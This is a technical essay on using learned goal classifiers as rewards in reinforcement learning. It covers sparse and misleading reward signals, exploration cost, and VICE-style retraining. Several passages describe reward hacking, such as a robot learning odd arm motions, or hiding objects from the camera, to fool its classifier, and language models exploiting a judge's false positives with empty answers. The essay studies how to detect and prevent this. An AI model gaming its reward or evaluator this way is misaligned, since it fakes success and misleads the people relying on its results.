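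The slope can lead away from the goal. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if an input grows without limit in almost any direction, a ReLU classifier becomes completely confident in one of its classes, which could be "finished". The proof does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so it is more of a concern for classifiers that receive positions or speeds. It also covers only ReLU-type units. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the output of a network with GELU, a smoother unit, grew without limit on both sides, although the shape of a single unit suggests that it should level off on one.

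Evidence suggests that a classifier's output tends to become flat on unfamiliar images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards a constant, usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool a network.

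For a classifier with 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, that best guess is 0.17, the share of positives. If the reward is log p, an ordinary unfinished observation with an output of 0.0001 earns −9.2, while a strange one with an output of 0.17 earns −1.8. The agent could therefore increase its reward by making the image unfamiliar, perhaps by holding its gripper in front of the camera. A 0/1 reward with a threshold of 0.85 would not create this incentive. Kang and colleagues did not test images from robots that explore, so it is unclear how often the problem would arise.

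### A corridor with a bend

Suppose the corridor now folds around a wall. Positions 0 to 4 run right along the bottom, position 5 is a gap at the end of the wall, and positions 6 to 10 run back left along the top. The goal is now two squares directly above the start, with the wall in between. Suppose also that the classifier receives a picture from above, and that its log-odds fall by 2 for every square of straight-line distance from the goal, as they did in the straight corridor.

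| Position | Steps to the goal | Straight-line distance | log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 | −4.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.5 | −7.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.0 | −7.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

Positions 0 and 8 now earn the same reward, although position 0 is ten steps from the goal and position 8 is two. Each of the first four steps in the right direction lowers the reward, so an agent that moves only when the reward increases stays at the start. The classifier is 100% accurate about which positions in this corridor are finished.

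Using log p as the reward can even change which behaviour is best. In an episode of 15 steps without discounting, standing still at the start earns −45.7, while walking to the goal and staying there earns −47.8. Walking earns more only in episodes of 16 steps or more. With p as the reward, walking earns 4.8 over 15 steps and standing still earns 0.7. But the agent would have to discover the walk without guidance from the reward, because p also falls at the start of the walk and then stays close to 0 until position 8. Log p does harm here because it enlarges small differences in p, which is also why it helped in the straight corridor.

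*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows both faults in a simulated maze, where a fully trained classifier gives no useful signal and a smoothed one gives misleading peaks. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), an account of the same work, adds that such classifiers have mostly succeeded on short tasks that need little exploration. This fits the corridor example, since an agent that starts at position 8 has no wall to get around.

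Robot tasks have similar obstacles. A memory module resting on the wrong slot may look almost installed, but the arm has to lift it away before inserting it properly. If the reward tracks appearance, lifting the module reduces the reward.

### How to check a classifier

An engineer can look for these faults before spending robot time on them, and can keep checking once training has started:

1. Record several successful and several failed attempts that were not in the training data, and plot p and log p at every step.
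2. Check whether the curve rises well before the end of the successful attempts, and whether it stays lower in the failed ones.
3. Collect a batch of attempts with the current policy, and check whether their rewards differ.
4. During training, compare the classifier's accuracy and the agent's reward with how often the agent really succeeds.

Gao and colleagues give such a plot for classifiers trained on edited pictures. For each of three real-robot tasks (wiping a table, switching a light and pushing a cube), they trained a classifier on 60 to 80 edited goal images and as many unedited observations. They then scored every frame of five successful attempts and shifted each curve to start at zero. They describe the average curves as nearly always rising and comparable to those from real goal images. Rewards based on a weaker editing method, or on how well the picture matched a text description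 of the task, did not track progress.

These curves are evidence against the claim that goal-classifier rewards are always sparse, but the published plot covers only successes, so a classifier that responded to elapsed time or to the arm's position could produce the same curve. Averages can also look smoother than the individual curves. If the output jumped from 0 to 1 in each of five attempts, but at a different moment each time, the average would climb in five steps of 0.2. It is therefore better to plot each attempt separately.

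Whether the signal looks flat also depends on its scale. Gao and colleagues' algorithm uses the network's raw score for "finished" as the reward, without converting it to a probability. As in the straight corridor, a raw score can rise steadily while the probability stays near 0. They did not train a policy on the real robot, so it is unknown whether these curves would have been good enough to learn from.

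The check on batches is needed because a curve along a successful attempt includes states that a beginner never reaches. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this for language models, where a reward model scores a language model's answers. They defined *reward variance* as the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the mean reward of the language model's answers to the same prompt. They proved that, however accurate the reward model is, the time needed to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises the lower bound tenfold. The same reward model can give high variance for one language model and low variance for another.

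For a robot, the closest equivalent is the variance in total reward between attempts from the same starting position. The proof concerns a particular family of learning methods for language models, so it supports this check only by analogy. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so rewards need a common scale before their variation can be compared. One way is to divide their standard deviation by the difference in reward between the start and the goal. For an agent that spends equal time at positions 0 to 4 of the straight corridor, the result is about 0.15 with log p and 0.00001 with p. A large value does not guarantee a useful signal, because shadows and camera noise also make rewards vary. Scoring several pictures of the same scene shows how much of the variation comes from shadows and noise.

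The fourth check helps to tell the faults apart. In each of these cases, the agent does not succeed:

| What the engineer observes | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is high, and the agent's reward stays low and barely changes | The signal is flat |
| The reward rises and then stalls below the level of goal observations | The slope is misleading |
| The reward reaches the level of goal observations | The agent is exploiting the classifier's errors |

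Accuracy on held-out examples cannot replace this comparison. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network trained to predict the true reward in a small grid game. The network's predictions closely matched that reward on moves from the training game, but a map of which pixels influenced its output, followed by tests on hand-made moves, showed that it had learned a different rule. In a changed version of the game, the learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal, and the true return would have been 0. An engineer can test a goal classifier in a similar way with photographs of the mug beside the coaster, the coaster without a mug, and the arm in its final position with the mug elsewhere.

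The most accurate reward is also not always the best one to learn from. Razin and colleagues found that a language model sometimes improved more with a learned reward than with the true one, if the learned reward varied more between the model's answers. In robotics, a retrained goal classifier has also produced better results than the true success signal. Measuring the success rate independently of the classifier, with a person or a sensor, is therefore worthwhile even when the classifier makes almost no errors.

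## What a flat reward costs in environment steps

If a goal classifier gives the same output for every observation in which the task is unfinished, the agent may learn how its actions change the scene, but it learns nothing about the task until it first succeeds. The first drawback of a flat reward is therefore the number of environment steps the agent needs to reach the goal by chance.

### Two corridors

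The search time depends heavily on what a wrong move costs. Take a straight corridor with the agent at position 0 and the goal at position n. The agent moves left or right at random, except at position 0, where the closed end leaves only a move to the right. Let hₖ be the average number of steps it takes to get from position k to k + 1. At the closed end, h₀ is 1. Anywhere else, the agent either moves right at once or drops back one position and has to recover the lost ground, so

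hₖ = 1 + ½(hₖ₋₁ + hₖ)

This gives hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + 2, and the values are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so a goal at distance 10 takes 100 steps on average.

That figure assumes each episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. If every episode ends after 10 steps, the agent has to choose right nine times in a row after the forced first move. This happens in one episode out of 512, so the search takes 5,120 steps on average.

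In a second corridor, each position offers two actions. One moves the agent forward and the other takes it back to the start, and which is which varies from position to position. To reach position n, a randomly acting agent has to reach n − 1, take one more step, and half the time begin again:

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ

The solution is Eₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For a corridor of 20 moves, that is 2,097,150 steps.

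If the agent also receives a reward for each correct move, it needs at most one wrong try at each position. Over 20 positions, it therefore takes at most 230 steps, made up of 20 wrong moves, 190 steps to walk back to where it was, and 20 correct moves to new positions.

| Distance n | First corridor, random moves | Second corridor, random moves | Second corridor, reward for each correct move (at most) |
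|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 62 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,046 | 65 |
| 20 | 400 | 2,097,150 | 230 |

Singh and colleagues' mug robot would take about three weeks to run 2,097,150 steps and less than four minutes to run 230. Real tasks can resemble either corridor. A robot can push a mug back if it pushes it slightly too far, but it has to start again if it knocks the mug off the table.

After the first success, the agent still has to learn which of its moves led to the goal. If it updates values one step at a time, only the last position before the goal gains value on the first success, and the position before that gains value on the next visit. In the second corridor with 20 moves, learning the whole route this way takes about 4.2 million steps, roughly twice the search time.

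A misleading reward can slow the agent more than a flat one does. If it makes the agent choose left 60% of the time in the first corridor, the average time to reach a goal at distance 10 rises from 100 steps to about 630.

### Searching systematically

The main objection to these exponential figures is that they assume aimless exploration. An agent could remember which actions it has tried, return each time to the furthest position it knows, and try the other action there. It would know a move was wrong because it would land back at the start. With no reward before the goal, it would cross the second corridor in at most 230 steps, the same limit as with a reward for each correct move.

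Such an agent does not need a special search program. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) studies *Q-learning*, in which the agent stores a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and updates it from the reward and the best value in the next state. If all values start at 0 and all rewards before the goal are 0, the values stay at 0 until the agent reaches the goal, so it wanders. Earlier work had concluded that this kind of search takes exponential time in many cases. Koenig and Simmons proved that a simple change to the task's representation or to the starting values is enough to make it tractable. A longer version, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describes the change in representation as "penalizing the agent for action executions".

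With a penalty of 1 per step, an action's value falls whenever the agent tries it, so actions it has not tried look better. Starting all values too high has the same effect without a penalty. In the second corridor, suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest value, does not discount, and replaces the old value completely at each update. No value can fall below the negative of the true number of steps to the goal, and these step counts add up to 630 over the corridor's 40 actions. Each step uses up about one unit of that total, so the search takes at most about 650 steps. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) also compares Q-learning with other methods that start without knowing what their actions do, and none has a worst case that grows more slowly than Q-learning's over all environments.

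The choice of reward formula therefore matters even when the classifier is flat. Log p is then the same negative number at every step, so it works as a step penalty. The 0/1 reward is always 0, so it adds no penalty. An agent rewarded with log p may search more systematically as a result, although neither reward contains information about where the goal is. However, the proofs cover agents that store a separate value for each state. A neural network that lowers its value estimate for one image also tends to lower it for similar images, including some the agent has never reached, so the advantage may be smaller when the agent learns from camera images.

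The penalty also has to apply to every action. In the grid game with an invisible path, Malegaonkar and colleagues tested a small penalty that applied only to stepping off the path, which an agent has to do to find the path. The penalty didn't change the best policy, but success fell to zero for all five networks with memory. The agents settled into behaviour that avoided the penalty. Adding a bonus for new observations raised success to between 13% and 59%, depending on the network and the type of bonus. A goal classifier whose output drops over the first steps of the right route, as in the corridor with a bend, could discourage exploration in a similar way.

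*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) points out that even the best general-purpose exploration strategies must visit every state at least once in the worst case. An agent can do this in a corridor with 20 positions, but a robot with several joints and a few loose objects has far more states than it could ever visit.

Random exploration often works better than the worst case suggests. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) reports that an agent can solve many environments by estimating how good each action is if all later actions are random, and then choosing the best one, sometimes after looking a few steps further ahead. The number of samples needed grows exponentially only with this "effective horizon", which is typically much shorter than the full task. The first corridor can be solved with this method. A random walker reaches the goal sooner from position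 6 than from position 5, so choosing the action with the highest value under random behaviour already moves the agent toward the goal.

### What a shaped reward can save

Potential-based shaping, which turns the reward r into r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), adds guidance without changing which policy is best. To see why, add up the extra terms over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each by its position:

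[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The Φ value of every state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is 0 in final states, only −Φ(s₀) remains. All episodes from the same starting state therefore gain the same amount, and their ranking does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this in every environment.

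An engineer could use a goal classifier this way, with log p as Φ and a separate reward of 1 for success. In the corridor with a bend, using log p directly as the reward gave a higher return for standing still at the start than for walking to the goal in a 15-step episode. With log p as the potential and no discounting, the added terms sum to 3.0 for both behaviors, so the reward for success makes walking better. But Φ still falls by 4.9 over the first four steps of the walk, which may make an agent less likely to take that route early in training. If the classifier is flat, the added term is the same at every step before the final one and gives no guidance.

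The number of steps a good reward signal saves depends on the layout of the environment. Gupta and colleagues assume that the designer has a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the best achievable value in each state, and that the true value is at most β times the estimate. If a state has an estimate of 0.2 and β is 2, the agent can get at most 0.4 by going there. If another action is worth 0.5, the agent can ignore that state and any states reachable only through it. In their analysis, the main term in the number of steps needed to learn grows with the number of states that remain after this pruning, instead of with the total number of states.

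Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in small mazes, comparing agents with and without guidance. Both explored systematically, with a bonus for actions they had rarely tried. Guidance helped a lot in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is at one end, because the agent could skip the other half. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Very inaccurate guidance slowed learning considerably in both corridors, which have few paths to the goal. In an open grid, inaccurate guidance did little harm until it was very poor. The guidance came from estimates that the researchers made by randomly rescaling the true values, so the experiments measure the benefit of nearly correct guidance but not the work of obtaining it.

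Good starting values can similarly reduce the number of environment steps an agent needs. Malegaonkar and colleagues cite a result by Wiewiora (2003) that links potential-based shaping to a particular choice of initial values. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* analyses a version of the exploration method R-MAX that starts from values known to be at least as high as the true ones. The paper's bound counts only the actions whose starting value is close to or above the best value in their state. If the starting values already show that an action is poor, the agent does not need to try it many times.

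### Why reward density is a poor measure of difficulty

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, argue that how often a reward occurs is a poor measure of how hard a task is. They define *reward density* as the share of all possible moves that earn more than the usual reward. In a small example map, 3 of 101 moves lead to the goal, so the density is 2.97%. Disabling up to four unrewarded moves raised the density to as much as 3.09%, but a randomly moving agent then reached the goal less often because some of the disabled moves had been useful.

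The change in density was tiny, so this example shows only that a denser reward can go with a harder task, not that density never matters. In a more informative second experiment, several agents had to cross two laser beams to reach an exit, and one agent could block a beam for the others. Molinghen and Lenaerts added a potential-based reward for each first crossing and delayed it by zero to four steps. The delay didn't change the number of rewards, but the agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner. They learned much more slowly with no crossing reward than with an immediate one.

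Molinghen and Lenaerts use the term *zero-incentive dynamics* for tasks where a necessary step gets no reward. Many tasks with goal classifiers fit this description. A robot putting a cup in a closed drawer must open the drawer first, but a picture of an open, empty drawer is a negative example for the classifier. The classifier's output could vary smoothly near the goal and still give no reward for opening the drawer.

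### Recent measurements

Three experiments from 2026 compare sparse and dense rewards directly. The researchers computed success and progress by rule from the true state of the task, not with a learned classifier, so the results show how much a flat reward slows learning when it contains no errors. In robot experiments with learned dense rewards, the rewards can also be inaccurate.

In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues, 2026), an agent rotates a crystal until one of its symmetry axes lines up with an X-ray beam. The agent trains in simulation, and its only input is images of the diffraction pattern. The dense reward depends on how much each rotation reduces the angle to the nearest target, plus a 100-point bonus for coming within five degrees. The sparse reward keeps the bonus but replaces the distance term with a penalty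 of 1 per step. Over five training runs with a cubic crystal, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same performance by the end.

The task suits a sparse reward. A cubic crystal has three equivalent axes, each of which can point either way along the beam, so about 1% of all orientations count as solved. An agent that rotates the crystal at random should find one fairly soon. The sparse reward also includes a step penalty, one of the two changes that make search tractable in the theory. The comparison therefore shows only that the disadvantage of a sparse reward can be temporary under favourable conditions.

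The other two experiments use versions of *group-relative policy optimisation*, a method that makes several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. In its standard form, attempt i receives the weight

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where Rᵢ is its total reward and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If every attempt in the group fails and earns 0, all the weights are 0 and the group contributes nothing. For a success rate of p and groups of G independent attempts, this happens with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. With groups of eight, that is 66% of groups at a success rate of 5%, and 92% at a rate of 1%.

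In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to solve puzzles by producing a video of the solution. With groups of 16 and a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots with paths that do not cross, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%. A dense reward for partly correct solutions made no clear difference on mazes (72.2%), where the model already succeeded often, but it more than tripled the success rate on FlowFree, to 7.9%.

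Zhu and colleagues attribute the FlowFree result to the lack of successes within groups, which is plausible but may be incomplete. At a success rate of 2.4%, about a third of groups of 16 should contain at least one success if all puzzles are equally hard. The successes may have come mostly from a few easy puzzles, which would leave far fewer useful groups. Or the successes may have been too few to outweigh the noise in training.

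Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, give an example with no successes. They train language models to carry out long tasks on a computer, such as rebuilding a database from damaged files. They tested one model before and after training, both times with eight attempts at each of 12 versions of the database task. All 192 attempts scored zero under the success-only reward, so none of the 24 groups of eight would have provided a gradient. A progress score, which compares the files with known correct intermediate results after each turn, varied within every group.

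Some of those zeros came from the test's rules. An attempt counted as a success only if the model submitted its work, and many attempts ran out of space for text before that happened. In one case, the model had rebuilt the whole database but not submitted it. When finished work isn't counted, the success rate drops and the reward becomes even flatter.

Hu and colleagues also found that standard potential-based shaping would not have helped here. In their analysis, each attempt's score is its total reward. With Φ set to 0 in final states, the shaping terms add up to the same amount for every attempt from the same start, so the failures would still be tied. They therefore keep a quarter of the final progress score in the total, so a failed attempt earns up to 0.25 and a successful one 1.25. This gives up part of the guarantee, because a policy that succeeds less often can earn more on average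 if its success rate is less than 20 percentage points lower and its failures come much closer to finishing.

A smaller model trained with the success-only reward scored an average of 0.25 on 18 separate tasks, the same as before training. When trained with the progress reward instead, it scored 0.29. With five attempts at each task, the model fully solved one task (6%) at least once after training with the success-only reward and two (11%) after training with the progress reward. The progress reward gave the model something to learn from, but the gain in solved tasks was small.

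In these experiments, results depended heavily on how often the agent succeeded at the start. An engineer can estimate that rate before training by running the initial policy. If an attempt lasts L steps and succeeds with probability p, the first success takes roughly L/p steps. With 150 steps per attempt at the mug robot's pace, that is about 22 minutes at a success rate of 10% and about 36 hours at 0.1%. If none of 50 trial attempts succeeds, the rate is probably below 6% and could be far lower. The engineer then needs either a reward that distinguishes better failures from worse ones or a way to raise the starting rate, such as demonstrations.

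## Retraining the classifier on the agent's own failures

An agent gets a high reward from a goal classifier whenever it reaches an observation that the classifier scores as finished, whether or not the task is done. In *classifier exploitation*, the agent finds observations that the classifier wrongly scores as finished and learns to return to them. The main remedy is to keep retraining the classifier throughout learning, with the agent's own observations added as negative examples. Retraining can also change the shape of the reward, and in some experiments the retrained classifier worked better than the true success signal.

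### How an agent exploits a fixed classifier

Exploitation follows from ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The engineer trains a classifier on goal observations and a limited set of negatives, then freezes it.
2. The agent tries varied actions, and some of them lead to observations unlike any in the training set.
3. The classifier gives a few of these a high score, because no training example constrained its output there.
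4. The learning algorithm makes the actions that led to the high score more likely, just as it would after a real success.
5. The agent returns more and more often, and the frozen classifier keeps paying the same reward.

Singh shows a robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it learned to move its arm in an odd way that made the classifier output 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker. The classifier's negative examples contained nothing like this movement.

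High accuracy on held-out examples does little to stop an agent from exploiting a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts one in 1,000 observations in which the task is unfinished. An agent that moved at random for the 6,200 steps of the mug task would encounter about six of these errors. Once it learns to go to one of them and stay there, nearly all its observations are false positives, and the unchanged classifier's accuracy on them falls from 99.9% to almost zero.

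Some exploits rely on the camera's limited view. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained reward models on images labelled with the true reward. In a simulated lifting task, the predicted reward stayed high after the arm had dropped the object, because the gripper was out of view. In a stacking task, the agent learned to hide all the objects from the camera. These models predicted a reward instead of a probability of success, but a goal classifier that receives only the camera image has the same weakness.

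An error does harm only if the agent can reach it and repeat it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic judges for language models, lists experiments that illustrate this. In one, researchers reversed the judge's verdict on up to 40% of questions, and training mostly slowed down or got gradually worse, although one model collapsed at 30%. In another, the language model found a judge's false positives on its own, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Empty answers made up 88% of those false positives. A model can give an empty answer to any question, but it has no single behaviour to repeat when the errors are scattered across questions.

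### VICE

Fu and colleagues proposed a method called *variational inverse control with events*, or VICE, which works as follows:

1. Collect goal observations, and start with an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator.
2. Run the current policy and record everything it visits.
3. Label all of these observations as negatives, including any that show a real success.
4. Train the discriminator to tell the goal observations from the negatives.
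5. Update the policy with a reward computed from the discriminator.
6. Return to step 2.

*SERL* offers VICE as an alternative to a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples, partly because VICE does not require the user to supply negatives.

The formula for the best possible classifier, D(s) = g(s)/(g(s) + q(s)), shows why exploiting a classifier error stops earning reward. Before the agent visits a strange arm position, that position is in neither training set, so the network's output there could be anything. After the visit, q(s) is above 0 while g(s) is still 0, so the best output is 0. The agent may find another error, but it too lasts only until the next retraining. How many errors the agent exploits before it runs out depends on how well the network generalises from one rejected arm position to similar ones.

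Fu and colleagues give the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here p_θ(s, a) is a neural network's estimate of the probability of success, up to a constant factor, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a. The second quantity is already known, so only the first has to be learned. The reward is the log-odds, which simplify to

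log D − log(1 − D) = log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The first term is high for states that look like success. The second is larger for actions the policy rarely picks: about 4.6 for an action with probability 0.01, and 0.7 for one with probability 0.5. This discourages the policy from settling on one behaviour too early. The formula leaves out how often the policy visits each state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the negatives a biased sample, so the connection to their theory of event probabilities is only approximate.

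VICE closely resembles a generative adversarial network, with the policy as the generator. One difference is that the policy can produce only observations it can reach by acting.

VICE also shares some of these networks' problems. *REBOOT* (2023), which used VICE to train a robot hand, describes instability and mode collapse as common. In *mode collapse*, a generator produces only a few of the many kinds of real examples. In the bookshelf task, the robot would then always use the same slot, which might not matter to the user. Instability is more serious, because the policy has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

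### Real successes among the negatives

VICE labels the agent's successes as negatives too, which seems likely to destroy the reward just as the agent starts to do well. With an ideal discriminator, this would not happen. Let w be the share of the agent's observations that show the finished task, and suppose that these look exactly like the goal observations. If training uses equal numbers of positives and negatives, then q(s) = w·g(s) for finished observations, and the best output is

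D(s) = 1 / (1 + w)

The classifier outputs 0.91 for a success when a tenth of the agent's observations are successes, 0.67 when half are, and 0.5 when all are. It still outputs 0 for observations of an unfinished task, so success still earns more reward.

Retraining can fail because the number of goal observations is limited. As the agent's successes come to resemble them, a neural network classifier can reduce its loss only by finding accidental differences, such as the lighting on the day the user took the photographs. It may then score real successes as low as failures.

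Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the harm from labelling an agent's successes as failures. Their agent had to go to a red ball in a grid world, and their discriminator learned to tell its attempts (the negatives) from demonstrations (the positives). They used the true reward to remove successful attempts from the negatives, without showing that reward to the agent. The mislabelled successes did most harm when there were few demonstrations. Removing them raised the success rate from 78.5% to 99.7% with about 2,000 demonstrations, but only from 99.4% to 99.8% with 64 times as many.

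Removing the successes requires knowing which attempts succeeded, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine. Xu and Denil instead treat the agent's observations as an unlabelled mixture. Suppose a share η of them are successes. Let L₁ be the average loss when every observation in a set has the label 1, and L₀ the average loss when every one has the label 0. The discriminator's loss is then

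η·L₁(positives) + max(0, L₀(agent's observations) − η·L₀(positives))

The subtraction uses the known positives to estimate and remove the loss from labelling successes as failures. The remainder inside the brackets estimates the loss on the real failures. That loss cannot be negative, so the maximum stops a flexible network from pushing the estimate below zero (in practice Xu and Denil allow a small tolerance).

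They tested this on a simulated arm that learned to lift an object, with 50 demonstrations as positives. An ordinary discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it was trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the ones it had not seen, which is direct evidence that it was memorising its positives. With the new loss, the discriminator accepted every demonstration in both sets, and the agent performed almost as well as the expert. On a harder stacking task, the agent did much better with the new loss than with the ordinary discriminator, but not as well as the expert.

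The engineer has to choose η, and the true share it estimates rises as the agent improves. Xu and Denil kept η fixed, and 0.5 worked best for lifting. The discriminator tended to reject everything at lower values and accept everything at higher ones. Like the grid-world experiment, these tests used demonstrations, so the size of the effect may differ with goal observations.

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) points out that even VICE's best possible classifier depends on how often each state occurs among the success examples, so maximising its reward need not maximise the chance of success. If 90 of 100 success photographs of a bookshelf show the book in the left slot and 10 show it in the right, and the agent has used both slots equally often, the classifier's log-odds of success are about 2.2 higher for the left slot. The agent can then earn more reward by carrying the book past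 a free slot on the right to the one on the left. A user can reduce this bias by photographing each acceptable arrangement about equally often.

### VICE against the true success signal

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on their three simulated tasks. The four-legged robot, or "ant", had to crawl to a point 3 metres away, the arm had to push its cylinder to a goal, and a point mass had to get through the maze. For comparison, they also trained agents with the true success signal, which was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. All three methods used the objective of succeeding at every step. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five runs, with the spread in brackets.

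| Task | Positives | Fixed classifier | VICE | True 0/1 signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended almost as far from the goal as it had started. With the objective of succeeding at least once, it ended 3.93 from the goal, which was further than where it started. The fixed classifier also did worse than the true signal on all three tasks. A flat but correct reward should have roughly matched the true signal, so the fixed classifier's errors must have added to the problem.

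Agents trained with VICE ended closer to the goal than agents trained with the true success signal on the ant and pusher tasks. This is evidence against calling goal-classifier rewards simply sparse, because a reward with no information beyond success should not outperform the success signal. The pusher result is more convincing because the difference is large compared with the spread. On the ant task, results with the true signal varied too much for five runs to show whether VICE was better.

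The choice of measure may account for part of the advantage. Once inside the goal region, an agent trained on the 0/1 signal gains nothing by moving closer to the centre, whereas a classifier's output may keep rising. But on the pusher task, Fu and colleagues also tried a hand-written dense reward based on the arm's distance from the cylinder and the cylinder's distance from the goal. VICE did about as well as this reward, which used the cylinder's true position, even though VICE received only images and joint readings.

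### A boundary that moves with the agent

One possible explanation is that retraining keeps the sloping part of the reward just ahead of the agent. In the earlier straight corridor example, the goal is at position 10 and the logistic classifier has a slope of 2. We now assume that each retraining puts the boundary halfway between the goal and the furthest position the agent has reached. The table shows how much the probability p rises if the agent goes one step beyond that position. The last column gives the same rise for a classifier whose boundary stays at 9.5.

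| Furthest position so far | Boundary after retraining | Rise in p, retrained | Rise in p, boundary at 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.006 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

At position 3, the next step is worth about 400 times as much with the retrained classifier. This advantage comes from the classifier's false positives, the positions short of the goal that it wrongly accepts. If the boundary stayed fixed at 6.5, the agent could stop short of the goal permanently. VICE labels the wrongly accepted positions as negatives after the agent visits them, which moves the boundary so that the next false positives lie closer to the goal. False positives can therefore lead the agent forward if retraining corrects them after it arrives.

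The reward may also fall wherever the agent spends much of its time. In *f-Policy Gradients*, Agarwal, Stone and colleagues (2023) studied a learning signal based on the ratio between how often the agent visits a state, q(s), and how common that state is among the goals, g(s). Before the agent has found the goal, this signal favours rarely visited states, which encourages exploration. An ideal discriminator's odds, g(s)/q(s), depend on the same ratio. Suppose a discriminator treats every unfinished state as if g(s) were 0.001. A state that makes up 30% of the agent's visits then has odds of 0.003, and one that makes up 1% has odds of 0.1, so their log-odds differ by 3.4.

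Both explanations require an imperfect discriminator. If it outputs 0 for every unfinished state, the reward doesn't rise as the agent gets closer to the goal or differ between common and rare states. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which uses VICE on a real robot, warns that the reward can be sparse if the classifier separates goal states from the agent's states too accurately. This is a particular risk early in training, when telling failures from successes is much easier than succeeding. *REBOOT* describes a similar problem with reusing data from earlier tasks. A classifier trained on the new goal images would probably give almost all of the old data a negligible reward.

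A sloped reward can also lead the agent the wrong way, as in the corridor with a bend. Li and colleagues found that VICE learned to reward straight-line closeness to the goal, and the agent got stuck. Agarwal and colleagues found that a discriminator-based method did not explore well enough to find the way around a wall in a grid world. Such methods also failed in larger mazes when the start was far from the goal. Agarwal and colleagues' own method, which estimates visit frequencies without a discriminator, did much better there.

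VICE's advantage over the true signal may therefore be limited to tasks with a fairly direct route to the goal. A moving boundary remains a plausible explanation, but Fu and colleagues did not test it. They report final distances and learning curves, but not how the reward changed across the state space during training.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

VICE was too slow for a real robot. On the ant and pusher tasks, it ran for 1,000 rounds of 10,000 environment steps, or 10 million in total, which would take about 100 days at the mug robot's pace. It also needed 500 to 10,000 positive examples, and Singh and colleagues put the usual number for image tasks at around 50,000. Their method, VICE-RAQ ("reinforcement learning with active queries", which are questions to a person during training), reduces both the training time and the number of positive examples needed.

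To save steps, they changed the learning algorithm. The original VICE is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns only from data collected with the current policy and then discards them. VICE-RAQ is *off-policy*. It stores all past steps in a *replay buffer* and learns from them repeatedly, using an algorithm called soft actor-critic. This required three further choices:

- The discriminator's negatives come from the whole buffer, with no correction for the fact that older policies produced many of them.
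- The program recalculates the reward for a stored step each time it uses that step, because the classifier has changed since the robot took it.
- The discriminator's formula needs an action for every positive, but a photograph has none, so the program samples one from the current policy.

To save positives, the program shows a person the highest-scoring image since the last query at fixed intervals, and the person labels whether the task is finished. Machine learning systems also commonly query the example with the most uncertain label, but Singh and colleagues found that this did not work well here. The aim is to find false positives, which by definition have high scores, and accuracy on obvious failures matters much less.

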